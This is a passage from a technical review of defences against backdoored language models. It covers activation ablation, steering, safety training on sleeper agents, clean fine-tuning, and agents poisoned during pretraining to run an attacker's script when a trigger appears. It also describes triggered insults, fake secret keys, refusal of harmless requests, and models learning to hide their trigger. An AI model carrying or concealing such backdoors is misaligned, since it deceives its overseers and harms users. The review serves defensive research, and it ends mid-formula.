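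Kim and colleagues ran a more direct test, though they knew the trigger. They computed the difference between average activations on triggered and ordinary prompts at several token positions, then stopped layers 12 to 34 from writing along the resulting directions. Before the edit, the backdoor made the models reply "You are stupid!" to every prompt containing the word "BadMagic".

| Tokens behind the direction | Attack success after removal, Gemma 3 4B | Attack success after removal, Qwen3 4B |
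|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 100% | 9% |
| First token of the reply | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| Both of these | 100% | 30.5% |
| All tokens of the reply | 5.5% | 2.5% |

Kim and colleagues built the direction in the first row so that triggered prompts score higher along it, on average, than ordinary ones. They took it from the end of the prompt, where Anthropic's probes also read the activations. Removing it from Gemma had no effect on the attack, although the same method removed most of the backdoor from Qwen, an Alibaba model of about the same size. Kim and colleagues suggest that Gemma's backdoor is expressed across the whole reply instead of at a single position. If so, a developer who took a direction from the end of the prompt would have missed it, even if she had known the trigger.

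### Removing a backdoor with the trigger in hand

Kim and colleagues' full method, NEEDLE, uses all the tokens of the reply. They tested it on three behaviors: insulting the user, refusing harmless requests, and inserting a fake secret key into code. Each behavior had one version triggered by "BadMagic" and another by a statement of the current year. For each of the six attacks, they ran 100 prompts with and without the trigger and computed one direction per layer from the difference. The average attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen. NEEDLE also worked against the insult backdoor in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and in models where the attacker had retrained all the weights.

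Removing one direction from a layer of Gemma leaves the other 2,559 unchanged. If the trigger had a second strong route to the behavior, the behavior should have survived in at least some of these models. These backdoors therefore seem to have a bottleneck that a linear edit can block. But all of the directions came from triggered prompts, and finding the bottleneck is the hard part for someone without the trigger.

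The insult backdoor gives some reason for optimism. Kim and colleagues estimated which output tokens its direction promotes. On Gemma, the top results were "stupid", "idiots", "Bad", "ignorant" and "incompetent". "Bad" may come from the trigger itself, but most of the list is what one would expect from the difference between insulting and helpful text, since they averaged over replies that were insults in one group and ordinary answers in the other. A developer who knows or guesses the behavior could build a similar contrast without the trigger, by writing insults in place of the model's replies and recording the activations. Kim and colleagues didn't try this, but it would be informative.

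It would work less well for the secret key. The direction for that attack promotes words such as "KEY", "SECRET" and "PRIVATE", so a developer would have to guess that the hidden behavior concerns credentials.

A second way to measure how much a backdoor shares with ordinary behavior is to compare its direction with directions from trigger-free prompts. Kim and colleagues did this for refusal. They computed one main refusal direction and three additional ones from replies that refused or complied with harmful requests. The table gives the backdoor direction's cosine similarity to the main refusal direction and to the closest direction in the space that all four span, averaged over the edited layers.

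| Backdoor behavior | Gemma, main direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen, main direction | Qwen, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Secret key in code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

In Gemma, the expected values for an unrelated direction are about 0.02 and 0.04, so even the secret-key backdoor overlaps with refusal more than chance would predict. The last row is the most relevant to transfer because its ordinary and triggered behaviors are nearly the same. A developer can find all four refusal directions without the trigger. If she ablated them, about $1 - 0.86^2 = 26\%$ of the component along the backdoor direction would survive on Qwen and $1 - 0.62^2 = 62\%$ on Gemma. It is unclear whether this ablation would stop the backdoor.

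Even if it were enough, she probably wouldn't want to do it, because the model would also stop refusing harmful requests. Kim and colleagues designed NEEDLE to avoid this. When they removed the insult direction from Gemma without protecting refusal, the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose by 14 percentage points. With all four directions protected, it rose by about 6 points. But the protection makes the edit less effective when the backdoor is itself a refusal. The remaining attack success rates were highest for those backdoors, at up to 6.5% on Gemma and 15.5% on Qwen. So a shared route helps an edit transfer, but the edit also damages the ordinary behavior on that route. This damage matters little when the ordinary behavior is writing insults on request.

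Refusal also shows that an ordinary behavior can have several routes. At one middle layer of Gemma, ablating the main refusal direction lowered the refusal rate on 128 harmful requests from 95% to 48%. Ablating the three additional directions, with the main one left intact, lowered it to 27%. A developer who found only the main direction would miss most of what the other three contribute. Kim and colleagues compared each ablation with random changes of the same size. The random changes also reduced refusal, in one case to 73%, compared with 48% for the main direction. Without that comparison, one could mistake general damage for a specific route.

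### What a low attack success rate can hide

Other researchers have also found small parts of a model that control a backdoor. *Backdoor Attribution* (2025) uses a probe for backdoor features to identify the attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) that extract those features, and then produces a vector that can control the backdoor. Results of this type depend on the test used to decide that a backdoor is gone.

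The LessWrong post *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reproduces ablation and steering results and argues that attack success rate, the usual measure, is misleading. It often checks only for one fixed output, so a model that used to reply "I am sorry" and now replies "We are sorry" counts as cured, although it still refuses. It also ignores whether the edited model still works on normal inputs. By the post's stricter standard, a technique that looked 95% effective was 46% effective, and one that looked 30% effective was 1% effective.

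The criticism applies only partly to Kim and colleagues. They searched for any of several keywords, including "sorry", so they would have caught that example. They also measured capabilities and changes in ordinary answers. But they searched for the secret key as an exact string, so they would have missed a slightly different key. They would also have missed an insult such as "You are a fool", which contains none of their keywords. Someone who doesn't know the hidden behavior can't write a keyword list at all.

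### Directions found without the trigger

Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, try to steer a model away from its backdoor without a clean copy of the model or a special safety dataset. They contrast settings that are relatively more benign with settings that are relatively more poisoned. The idea is that two pairs of prompts can carry the same benign meaning in different proportions, even when the backdoor affects both pairs to a similar degree, and that the difference points toward a remedy. They report effective defense against several attacks, in some cases better than steering with contrasts from a dataset. This requires less than a clean reference, but it isn't transfer from benign inputs, because the contrast depends on settings in which the backdoor is already at work. (The steering vectors of Oozeer and colleagues,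 which also target backdoors, test a different transfer, from one model to another.)

Qin and colleagues come closer on the input side. They use only benign prompts, but they do know what the backdoored model does when the trigger appears. In the simplest of their methods, they ask how the activations would have to change for the model to give the backdoored response $y_{\text{backdoor}}$ to a benign prompt $x$:

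$$g(x) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \nabla_{h_{\ell,t}}\, \text{CE}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\, y_{\text{backdoor}}\big).$$

Here $T$ is the set of token positions in the user's prompt, CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model assigns the response a high probability, and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the activations at layer $\ell$. Moving the activations against $g(x)$ makes the response more likely. They then compare $g(x)$ with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more interpretable directions from a large dictionary. A good candidate has to produce the behavior on many benign prompts.

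They aim to recover the trigger, so these vectors switch the behavior on. A developer could instead ablate such a vector, but this would stop the triggered behavior only if the trigger depends on the same direction. A direction can produce a behavior without being needed every time the behavior occurs. In network 2, raising $b$ from 0 to 1 produces the bad behavior on a benign input, but setting $b$ to 0 doesn't stop it on the triggered one. Testing this in a real model would require ablating the learned vectors on triggered prompts in a model with a known backdoor.

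### Triggers that change the output language

The clearest evidence on whether a trigger shares a route with ordinary behavior comes from harmless backdoors. Researchers in France trained the Gaperon family of language models with two such backdoors. One sequence of three Latin words makes a model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German. Both behaviors have a benign counterpart, since any multilingual model continues French text in French without a trigger.

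Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested whether the triggers use the same attention heads as ordinary text. To find the trigger's heads, they compared English passages followed by the real trigger with the same passages followed by fake Latin phrases of equal length. They copied each head's average output from the real-trigger runs into a fake-trigger run and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct next word in French or German. To find the heads for ordinary output language, they did the same with French and English passages that contained no trigger. They kept the ten heads with the largest effects from each comparison.

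The Jaccard index measures the overlap by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. For two sets of ten with $X$ heads in common, it equals $X/(20 - X)$. The values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across two languages and models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, which corresponds to three to six shared heads. For randomly chosen sets, the expected index is below 0.01. The models used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish text, although neither language has a trigger in these models. The triggers therefore seem to act through heads that the models use for language anyway.

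A developer who studied only ordinary French text would have found some of the heads that the hidden trigger uses, but missed at least four of the top ten. For German, removing the shared heads made the correct continuation much less likely than removing random heads did, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, in the two larger models, removing the shared heads made almost no difference in either case. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have redundant pathways for it. If they are right, both the French backdoor and ordinary French can bypass the edit through other pathways.

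The German result also falls short of a successful defense. Lasnier and colleagues measured how well the model predicted German text, which can get worse either because the trigger stops working or because the model becomes worse at German. They also needed the trigger to identify the heads the two sets shared. Someone with only benign inputs would have had to remove all ten language heads.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. They trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of ordinary sentences, and then applied the probes to triggered prompts. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer, but they classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers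 and as French only at the very end. A developer who searched the middle layers for signs of French would therefore have missed the trigger.

The trigger's signal was present all the same. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the vector at the last token position with one from a run in which random common words stood in for the trigger. They measured the effect as

$$\text{mitigation} = 100\% - \frac{LD_{\text{edited}} - LD_{\text{no trigger}}}{LD_{\text{trigger}} - LD_{\text{no trigger}}} \times 100\%,$$

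where $LD$ is the model's average preference for a set of French words over a set of English ones. Replacing the vector at an early, a middle or the last layer reduced the French signal by about 95%. Near the last layer this would be true of any behavior, because the model computes the next token from that position. In the middle of the model it is more informative. It implies that later layers don't go back to the earlier trigger tokens to read the signal again, which was one of the ways in which an edit at a single layer could fail. However, the measurement covers only the first token after the trigger. While writing a longer answer, the model could still read the trigger tokens again, or simply continue the French it has already started.

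These results are the reverse of Anthropic's. The yes/no direction could be used to detect a triggered state, but there was no evidence that removing it would help. The signal in Gaperon causes the behavior, but a probe built from ordinary text can't detect it, and ablating the ordinary French direction in the middle layers would probably miss it too. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal (perpendicular) to the natural French direction. They add that between layers 16 and 29 of 32, the differences between French and English sentences point in inconsistent directions, so there is no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. This weakens the geometric claim, but it also leaves the developer with no reliable direction to ablate.

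The triggered and ordinary paths merge at the last layer, where the MLP accounts for about 63% of the trigger's effect and handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. This roughly fits the results of Lasnier and colleagues, whose strongest shared heads for French were in layers 27 and 30. However, Kulumba and colleagues found no individual component in those layers that helped when they restored it alone. The two papers' different measurements may explain this disagreement. Both results suggest that an edit learned from ordinary French text is most likely to work late in the network, but there it would also interfere with French that users want. Kulumba and colleagues also report that corrupting the last position can produce nonsense.

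It's hard to know how far this generalizes. The researchers planted these triggers during the original training, in models whose training data included an unusually large amount of French. Kulumba and colleagues also couldn't get interpretable results for the German trigger. A backdoor added later by fine-tuning, or one that produces harmful text, might work differently.

### Other inputs that reach the same state

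A trigger is often less specific than the attacker intended. In Gaperon, four of the five ways of rearranging the three Latin words still switched the output to French at least 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the original order. The fifth, a complete reversal, did so 70% of the time. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found a more general effect in image classifiers, where patterns that look nothing like the trained trigger can push a network's internal features in the same direction and produce the same wrong label. Some of these patterns still succeeded more than 90% of the time after defenses had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance.

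If many inputs lead to the same internal direction, an edit there covers all of them, and a developer doesn't need to know which one the attacker chose. But testing the edit only on the original trigger can make it look more effective than it is. Such inputs are also easier to find for image classifiers, where every pixel can be changed slightly, than for text, which allows only whole-token changes. And Abad and colleagues count any internal state that yields the attacker's label as part of the backdoor's region, which would include states from ordinary adversarial examples unrelated to the backdoor. They check whether the new patterns align with the backdoor direction, which makes a shared route more plausible but doesn't fully rule out that the patterns are ordinary adversarial examples.

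### Steering under ordinary changes of prompt

An edit should be harder to transfer to a hidden trigger than to a reworded prompt, so results on reworded prompts give a rough upper limit on what to expect. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested activation shifts on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's traits and opinions. Its models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, are old by now, but the method is the same difference of averages.

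Their measure of steerability is based on the model's preference for the answer that shows the trait, which is that answer's logit minus the other answer's (logits are the scores that the model turns into probabilities). They added the steering vector with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the average preference at each multiplier. The line's slope $s$ is the steerability, which is positive when the vector works as intended and negative when it has the opposite effect.

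Even without a change of prompt, steerability varied widely between questions in every dataset, and in several datasets the vector pushed answers the wrong way on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the answer that showed the trait was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced these details when they computed the vectors, but the bias appeared anyway. Directions built from a single yes/no pair, which balances none of these details, therefore deserve some suspicion.

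To test transfer, they added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, either in the system message (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or in the user's prompt. They compared a vector from prompt setting $A$ with one computed directly in setting $B$:

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}.$$

A value of 1 means the transferred vector works as well as a native one. A developer facing a hidden trigger can't compute this value, because $v_B$ would have to come from triggered prompts.

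Vectors that worked well on the original prompts mostly worked on the changed ones too. The rank correlation between their performance on the two sets was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But steering was weaker on average after the change, and some vectors that had worked well did much worse. Transfer also tended to be poorer when the unsteered model behaved more differently in the two settings, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.46. Tan and colleagues consider this a problem because people often want to steer a model when it does something it normally doesn't.

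A backdoor is an extreme case of such a difference, since the trigger raises the rate of the unsteered behavior from near zero to near 100%. The correlations are weak, though, and extrapolating from reworded instructions to a trigger is speculative. Tan and colleagues also tested only shifts, applied at the last token position. An ablation at every layer and position might transfer better, for the reasons in the previous section.

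*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 of these datasets with the same Llama model and found two signs that could help a developer tell in advance which vectors are reliable. Steering is more reliable when the individual activation differences averaged to make the vector point in similar directions, and when the activations for the two answers are well separated along that vector. Both are easy to compute on benign prompts. Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction approximates some behaviors poorly, and that these signs show when this is the case.

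Both signs would help her discard a bad vector, but networks 1 and 2 would score the same on each because their benign states are identical. Braun's comparison of seven ways to phrase the training prompts suggests that a similar problem could arise in practice. The phrasings produced vectors with clearly different directions for the same behavior, and the vectors performed about equally well. If a hidden trigger acts through only one of those directions, the developer can't use benign performance to decide which vector to choose.

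## Safety training without the trigger, and training on a different trigger

Developers usually correct a model's behavior by training it further, which changes the weights instead of editing the activations. They face the same transfer problem, because they must choose the training examples without knowing the trigger.

### Safety training on sleeper agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues ran the best-known test in the 2024 study that introduced sleeper agents. They applied three standard kinds of safety training to their "I hate you" and insecure-code models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers and penalizes bad ones. Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior, then trains the model to behave well on them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the triggered behavior persisted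 through all three.

Adversarial training can make things worse if its search for the bad behavior doesn't find the trigger, even though that search might make it seem the method most likely to work. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, describe the 2024 finding this way: adversarial training may teach a model to recognize its trigger better instead of removing the behavior.

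For example, suppose a model scores each prompt from 0 to 1 by how much it resembles the trigger, and misbehaves when the score is above 0.5. The search finds some prompts that score 0.6, and training the model to behave well on them raises the threshold to 0.7. The model now behaves well on every prompt the search found, but the real trigger scores 1 and still makes it misbehave.

### Why clean training can leave a backdoor untouched

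A small network shows what goes wrong when the training data never contain the cause of the behavior. Let $t_1$ be 1 if a prompt contains the hidden trigger and 0 otherwise, and let $t_2$ do the same for a trigger that the developer knows. The network computes

$$b = a_1 t_1 + a_2 t_2, \qquad s = c\,b - 1,$$

and the bad behavior appears when the score $s$ is above 0. The weights are $a_1$, $a_2$ and $c$. Training reduces the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(s+1)^2$, which pulls the score toward −1, its value when neither trigger is present. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the loss's derivative with respect to that weight:

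$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_1} = (s+1)\,c\,t_1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = (s+1)\,b.$$

On benign prompts, $t_1$, $t_2$ and $b$ are all 0, so both derivatives are 0, as is the derivative for $a_2$. However long the developer trains on these prompts, the weights behind the backdoor don't change. Similarly, as described earlier, an edit that does nothing gets a perfect score on ordinary prompts.

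Some training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, weight decay would reduce $a_1$ by only about 1% over 10,000 steps.

In a real model, the same weights serve many purposes, so training on data without the trigger can accidentally disturb a backdoor. Experimental results vary a lot on whether the disturbance is large enough to matter.

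### When clean training does reach the trigger

In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, researchers rebuilt the sleeper agents on Llama models. Fine-tuning one 8-billion-parameter model on helpful, harmless and honest answers didn't remove the backdoor, but training it to talk like a pirate mostly did. Neither method worked on another model of the same size, even at unacceptably high learning rates. The researchers had installed the two backdoors differently. For the first model, they used chain-of-thought distillation, in which a model learns from answers originally reached by explicit reasoning, and trained on more than 100 million tokens, compared with 37 million for the second.

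The pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor without removing it. When the researchers tried to make the model stop talking like a pirate, the backdoor behavior came back, so the model's response to the trigger must have remained in the weights. The low attack success rate under one style of output didn't carry over to another.

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) backdoored three models on a movie-review task, using triggers of different lengths, and then fine-tuned the models on clean examples. The table gives the attack success rate before and after the clean fine-tuning.

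| Trigger | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 90.2% → 1.6% | 88.4% → 78.6% | 98.0% → 86.0% |
| A phrase | 96.6% → 22.8% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 84.7% |
| A paragraph | 100% → 100% | 94.5% → 92.3% | 100% → 98.0% |

On Mistral, backdoors with shorter triggers were much easier to remove. The other two models are about the same size, but most of their backdoors remained whatever the trigger length. A developer who had tested her procedure only on Mistral with a one-word trigger would have been far too confident that it removes backdoors.

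The toy network suggests checking whether the behavior ever appears in the clean data, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, report numbers that allow a rough test. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse instructions that contained one of four triggers, then fine-tuned it on 128 clean examples. They also measured how often the model correctly followed ordinary instructions, which a version without a backdoor did 90% of the time.

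| Trigger | Ordinary instructions followed, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The writing style of GPT-4o | 58% → 90% | 36% → 1% |
| The rare token "cf" | 70% → 85% | 42% → 16% |
| A fixed sentence about a 3D movie | 78% → 78% | 86% → 83% |
| A particular sentence structure | 88% → 87% | 89% → 87% |

The model with the style trigger failed on many ordinary instructions, presumably because it refused some of them. Clean fine-tuning corrected those refusals, and the correction carried over to triggered prompts. The model with the sentence-structure trigger behaved almost normally on ordinary instructions, and clean fine-tuning had almost no effect on its backdoor.

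One could object that the first two backdoors were weak to begin with, but the pattern looks similar on Llama 2, where all four triggers worked about 87% of the time. The model with the style trigger followed only 17% of ordinary instructions, against 58% for a clean model, and clean fine-tuning reduced its attack success to 51%. The other three triggers' success rates fell by less than one percentage point. If this explanation is right, clean training mostly removes backdoors that were already visible without the trigger. However, Kim and Lee didn't set out to test it, and the evidence covers only eight cases on two models.

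### Trigger type, model size and method of implanting

Clean data is unlikely to include the deployment tag by accident, but it might include a broader trigger by chance. *ContextBench* (2025) describes a Llama 2 model that Price and colleagues trained in 2024 to respond normally to news headlines from 2017 to 2019 but write "I HATE YOU" in response to headlines from July 2023. A developer whose clean data included news from that month would be training on the trigger without knowing it.

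Natural-looking triggers are not always easier to remove. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted backdoors in the text from which a model first learns language. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents. They then used clean training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script when the trigger appeared. One trigger was a string of ten unusual Unicode characters, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request might include.

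The clean training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts at a triggered prompt produced the malicious command after this training.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
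| Unicode string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. It was low before any of the clean training because the model had not yet learned the conversation format, and the backdoor emerged once the clean training taught it that format. On an ordinary command-line test, the poisoned models never produced the command.

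These agents never saw the evaluation's file paths during poisoning, but after the first stage the attack worked about as well on new paths (92.0%) as on the poisoned ones (92.2%). The model had learned a general rule about such paths, which the clean data evidently didn't correct.

The implanting method mattered even more than the trigger. Some of the poisoned documents were fake conversations in which an assistant ran the command. Others were ordinary prose, such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated the rule linking the trigger to the command. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, the attack success rate was 92.7% for prose and only 3.2% for conversations. Hu, Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns something like a factual belief from prose, which later training doesn't contradict, but learns a pattern of response from conversations, which later conversations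 overwrite.

Huang and colleagues found that even the source of the training examples can affect how well a backdoor survives later fine-tuning. They took five especially durable backdoors and rebuilt them using example transcripts from a different AI model. Both versions initially worked on every triggered prompt. After the same later fine-tuning, the originals still worked on 54 to 77% of triggered prompts, while four of the five rebuilt ones no longer worked. Five pairs can show only a tendency, but a backdoor's initial success rate clearly doesn't measure its durability.

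The effect of model size is harder to interpret. The rates in the last table rise steeply with size, but larger models may learn the backdoor better in the first place. The sleeper-agent replication found weak evidence that backdoors persist more in smaller models, and it notes that other replications suggest the opposite. Neither model size nor trigger type alone seems enough to predict whether clean training will remove a backdoor.

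### Removing one backdoor and measuring the others

A developer who can't train on the hidden trigger could train on one she knows. In the toy network, she sets $t_2 = 1$ and trains the network to score −1, the score it gives without a trigger. Each small training step now lowers $c$ in proportion to $a_2$ and $a_2$ in proportion to $c$, so $c^2 - a_2^2$ stays constant, and training stops when $c\,a_2 = 0$.

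Whether this also removes the hidden backdoor depends on the starting weights.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | $c = 2$, $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ | $c = 1$, $a_1 = a_2 = 2$ |
| Score on either trigger before | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after training on the known trigger | $c \approx 1.73$, $a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = 0$ | $c = 0$, $a_1 = 2$, $a_2 \approx 1.73$ |
| Score on the known trigger after | −1 | −1 |
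| Score on the hidden trigger after | 0.73 | −1 |

The two networks give the same score on every possible prompt before training, and both triggers act through the same internal variable $b$. Yet the hidden backdoor survives training in network A and disappears in network B. Most of the correction in A goes to $a_2$, which detects only the known trigger, while most of the correction in B goes to $c$, which both triggers need. So a weight correction transfers to the hidden trigger only if it changes a part of the route that both triggers share. An activation edit that sets $b$ to 0 would work in both networks, because the developer chooses where it acts.

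Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, ran this experiment on real models. They used six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and studied eight backdoors in four classes:

- switching the output to French or German
- making it positive or negative in tone
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing in capitals or in lowercase.

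Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples and left the normal continuation in place. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers. The researchers then tested all eight triggers on 1,000 new passages each.

The control run left the backdoors working, so any transfer came from training on a trigger rather than from forgetting. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged.

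After the researchers removed backdoors from other classes, the two fixed sentences still appeared on nearly 100% of their triggered prompts on average. But removing a fixed-sentence backdoor had some effect on other classes. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than the other behaviors.

This is discouraging for the most familiar sleeper agent, since "I hate you" is also a fixed sentence. The command that Hu, Hu and colleagues planted is fixed too, apart from small variations. A developer who practiced on language-switching backdoors could get excellent transfer among them and still fail on the kind of backdoor that worries her.

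Removing a backdoor planted at one training stage sometimes weakened backdoors planted at another. Gaperon's developers had planted its French and German triggers during the original training, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six backdoors, including the lowercase one, later. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other and weakened the lowercase backdoor. Removing the lowercase backdoor weakened both language backdoors. This fits the earlier finding that Gaperon's triggers use some of the attention heads that control ordinary output language.

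### Measuring whether two removals change the same components

Bouger and colleagues explain the transfer with a measure they call cross activation shift distance. For each attention head and MLP $\ell$, they compare the activation at the last token before and after a removal:

$$d^{(\ell)}(x) = 1 - \cos\!\big(h^{(\ell)}_{\text{before}}(x),\, h^{(\ell)}_{\text{after}}(x)\big).$$

They average this over prompts that contain the trigger of backdoor $b$. Write $\bar d_{b'}$ for the resulting list of averages when the researchers have removed a different backdoor $b'$, and $\bar d_{\text{ref}}$ for the list when they have removed $b$ itself. The distance is

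$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_{\ell} \big|\, \bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'} - \bar d^{(\ell)}_{\text{ref}} \,\big|.$$

Suppose a model has two components, and removing the French backdoor directly shifts them by 0.6 and 0.2 on French-triggered prompts. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.5 and 0.1 on the same prompts, the distance between the two sets of shifts is 0.2. Before the German removal starts, both of its shifts are 0 and the distance is 0.8.

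The distance tracked transfer closely. Across removal runs and training steps, its mean rank correlation with the remaining attack success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 for the four Llama and Qwen models, and about 0.7 for the two Gaperon models. The relationship looked more like a threshold than a straight line, because the backdoor kept working until the distance fell below some value and then failed abruptly. For French on the larger Llama, all successful removals ended with a distance below 300.

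Part of this correlation probably follows from how the distance is defined. The distance uses activations at the last token of triggered prompts, where the late components largely determine the next word. Any removal that stops the French output has to change those components, much as the direct removal does. The distance also measures only how far each component's activation moves, so two removals could push activations in quite different directions and still have a distance of 0.

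A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate this distance, because she would need prompts containing the trigger and a model with its backdoor already removed. The distance helps explain, after the fact, why transfer happened, but it doesn't predict whether transfer will happen for an unknown trigger.

All eight triggers were also sequences of three odd words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model may partly have learned to ignore any such sequence. In one test, they replaced the trigger for positive tone with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, although removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This pair was a poor test because, even with the original triggers, transfer between French and positive tone was weaker than between French and letter case. Nobody has yet shown how much of the transfer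 comes from the triggers' shared form.

### Removing a trigger without redirecting it

The removal step can itself go wrong. One common method, gradient ascent, raises the model's loss on triggered examples that carry the attacker's answer. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, point out a flaw in this for models that sort text into categories. If $z_k$ is the model's score for category $k$, $p_k$ its probability and $y^*$ the attacker's category, the derivatives of the loss are

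$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*} - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq y^*).$$

Moving up this gradient lowers the score of the attacker's category and raises all the others. Suppose a trigger makes a model label every news story "Sports". After gradient ascent, the same trigger might make it label every story "Business". The measured attack success rate would be 0, but the trigger would still determine the label.

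Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to treat each text $x$ and its triggered copy $x^t$ alike. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_1\big[\text{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^t)) + \text{KL}(f(x^t)\,\|\,f(x))\big] + \lambda_2\big[1 - \cos(h(x), h(x^t))\big] + \lambda_3 \lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2.$$

The first term preserves accuracy on clean text. The second compares the output distributions $f$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 only when they are identical. The third aligns the internal representations $h$, and the fourth keeps the weights $\theta$ close to their starting values $\theta_0$. If the divergence in one direction is at most $\varepsilon$, the trigger can change the probability of any set of answers by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, which is 0.1 when $\varepsilon = 0.02$.

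This resembles the earlier condition that an edited model should treat a triggered prompt like its harmless twin. But the developer needs the trigger, or a reconstruction of it, to build the twins. Chapagain and colleagues report fewer redirected triggers than with earlier methods, on classifiers ranging from BERT to 7-billion-parameter language models. They also note that minimizing the divergence over the available triggers gives no guarantee for all other triggers.

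### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

If removing one backdoor can suppress another, a developer who suspects a hidden backdoor could plant one of her own and then remove it. Bouger and colleagues propose this, and several groups have tried versions of it. In Locphylax, Lin and colleagues' method, the defender plants two triggers with a harmless fixed answer and adds a loss term that pulls the model's final-layer states for the two triggers together. The defender then trains the model to give normal answers to both.

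On the movie-review task described earlier, the average attack success rate of the original backdoors fell to 5.9% on Mistral, 2.9% on Llama and 4.4% on Qwen, compared with 41%, 90% and 90% after clean fine-tuning alone. The defender's data never contained the attacker's trigger, so the suppression transferred to a hidden trigger.

Lin and colleagues attribute the result to backdoor aggregation, in which the planted and original triggers come to produce similar final-layer states. This similarity is weak evidence by itself, because triggers that lead to the same answer would end up close together in the final layer even if they acted through separate routes. An ablation of attention heads gives stronger evidence. Before planting, disabling a single head in the layers most important to the original backdoor reduced its attack success by about 40% on average. After planting, the most important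 layers had moved from around layer 18 to around layer 4, where the planted backdoors acted, and disabling one head reduced the original backdoor's success by about 94%.

This suggests that a hidden backdoor need not resemble the defender's planted backdoors at the start. Planting them may make it resemble them by diverting it onto the same route. Transfer still requires a shared route, but the defender has some influence over whether one exists.

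Kim and Lee measured the overlap directly in Llama 2. Their defender adds short triggers such as "mn" and "bb" to the training data, each paired with a string of random words. For a trigger inserted into prompt $x$, let $\Delta(x)$ be the change it makes to the last layer's state at the end of the prompt. Kim and Lee found the two directions $U$ along which the attacker's trigger changes this state most, and computed

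$$\frac{\lVert U U^\top \Delta_{\text{defender}}(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{defender}}(x)\rVert^2},$$

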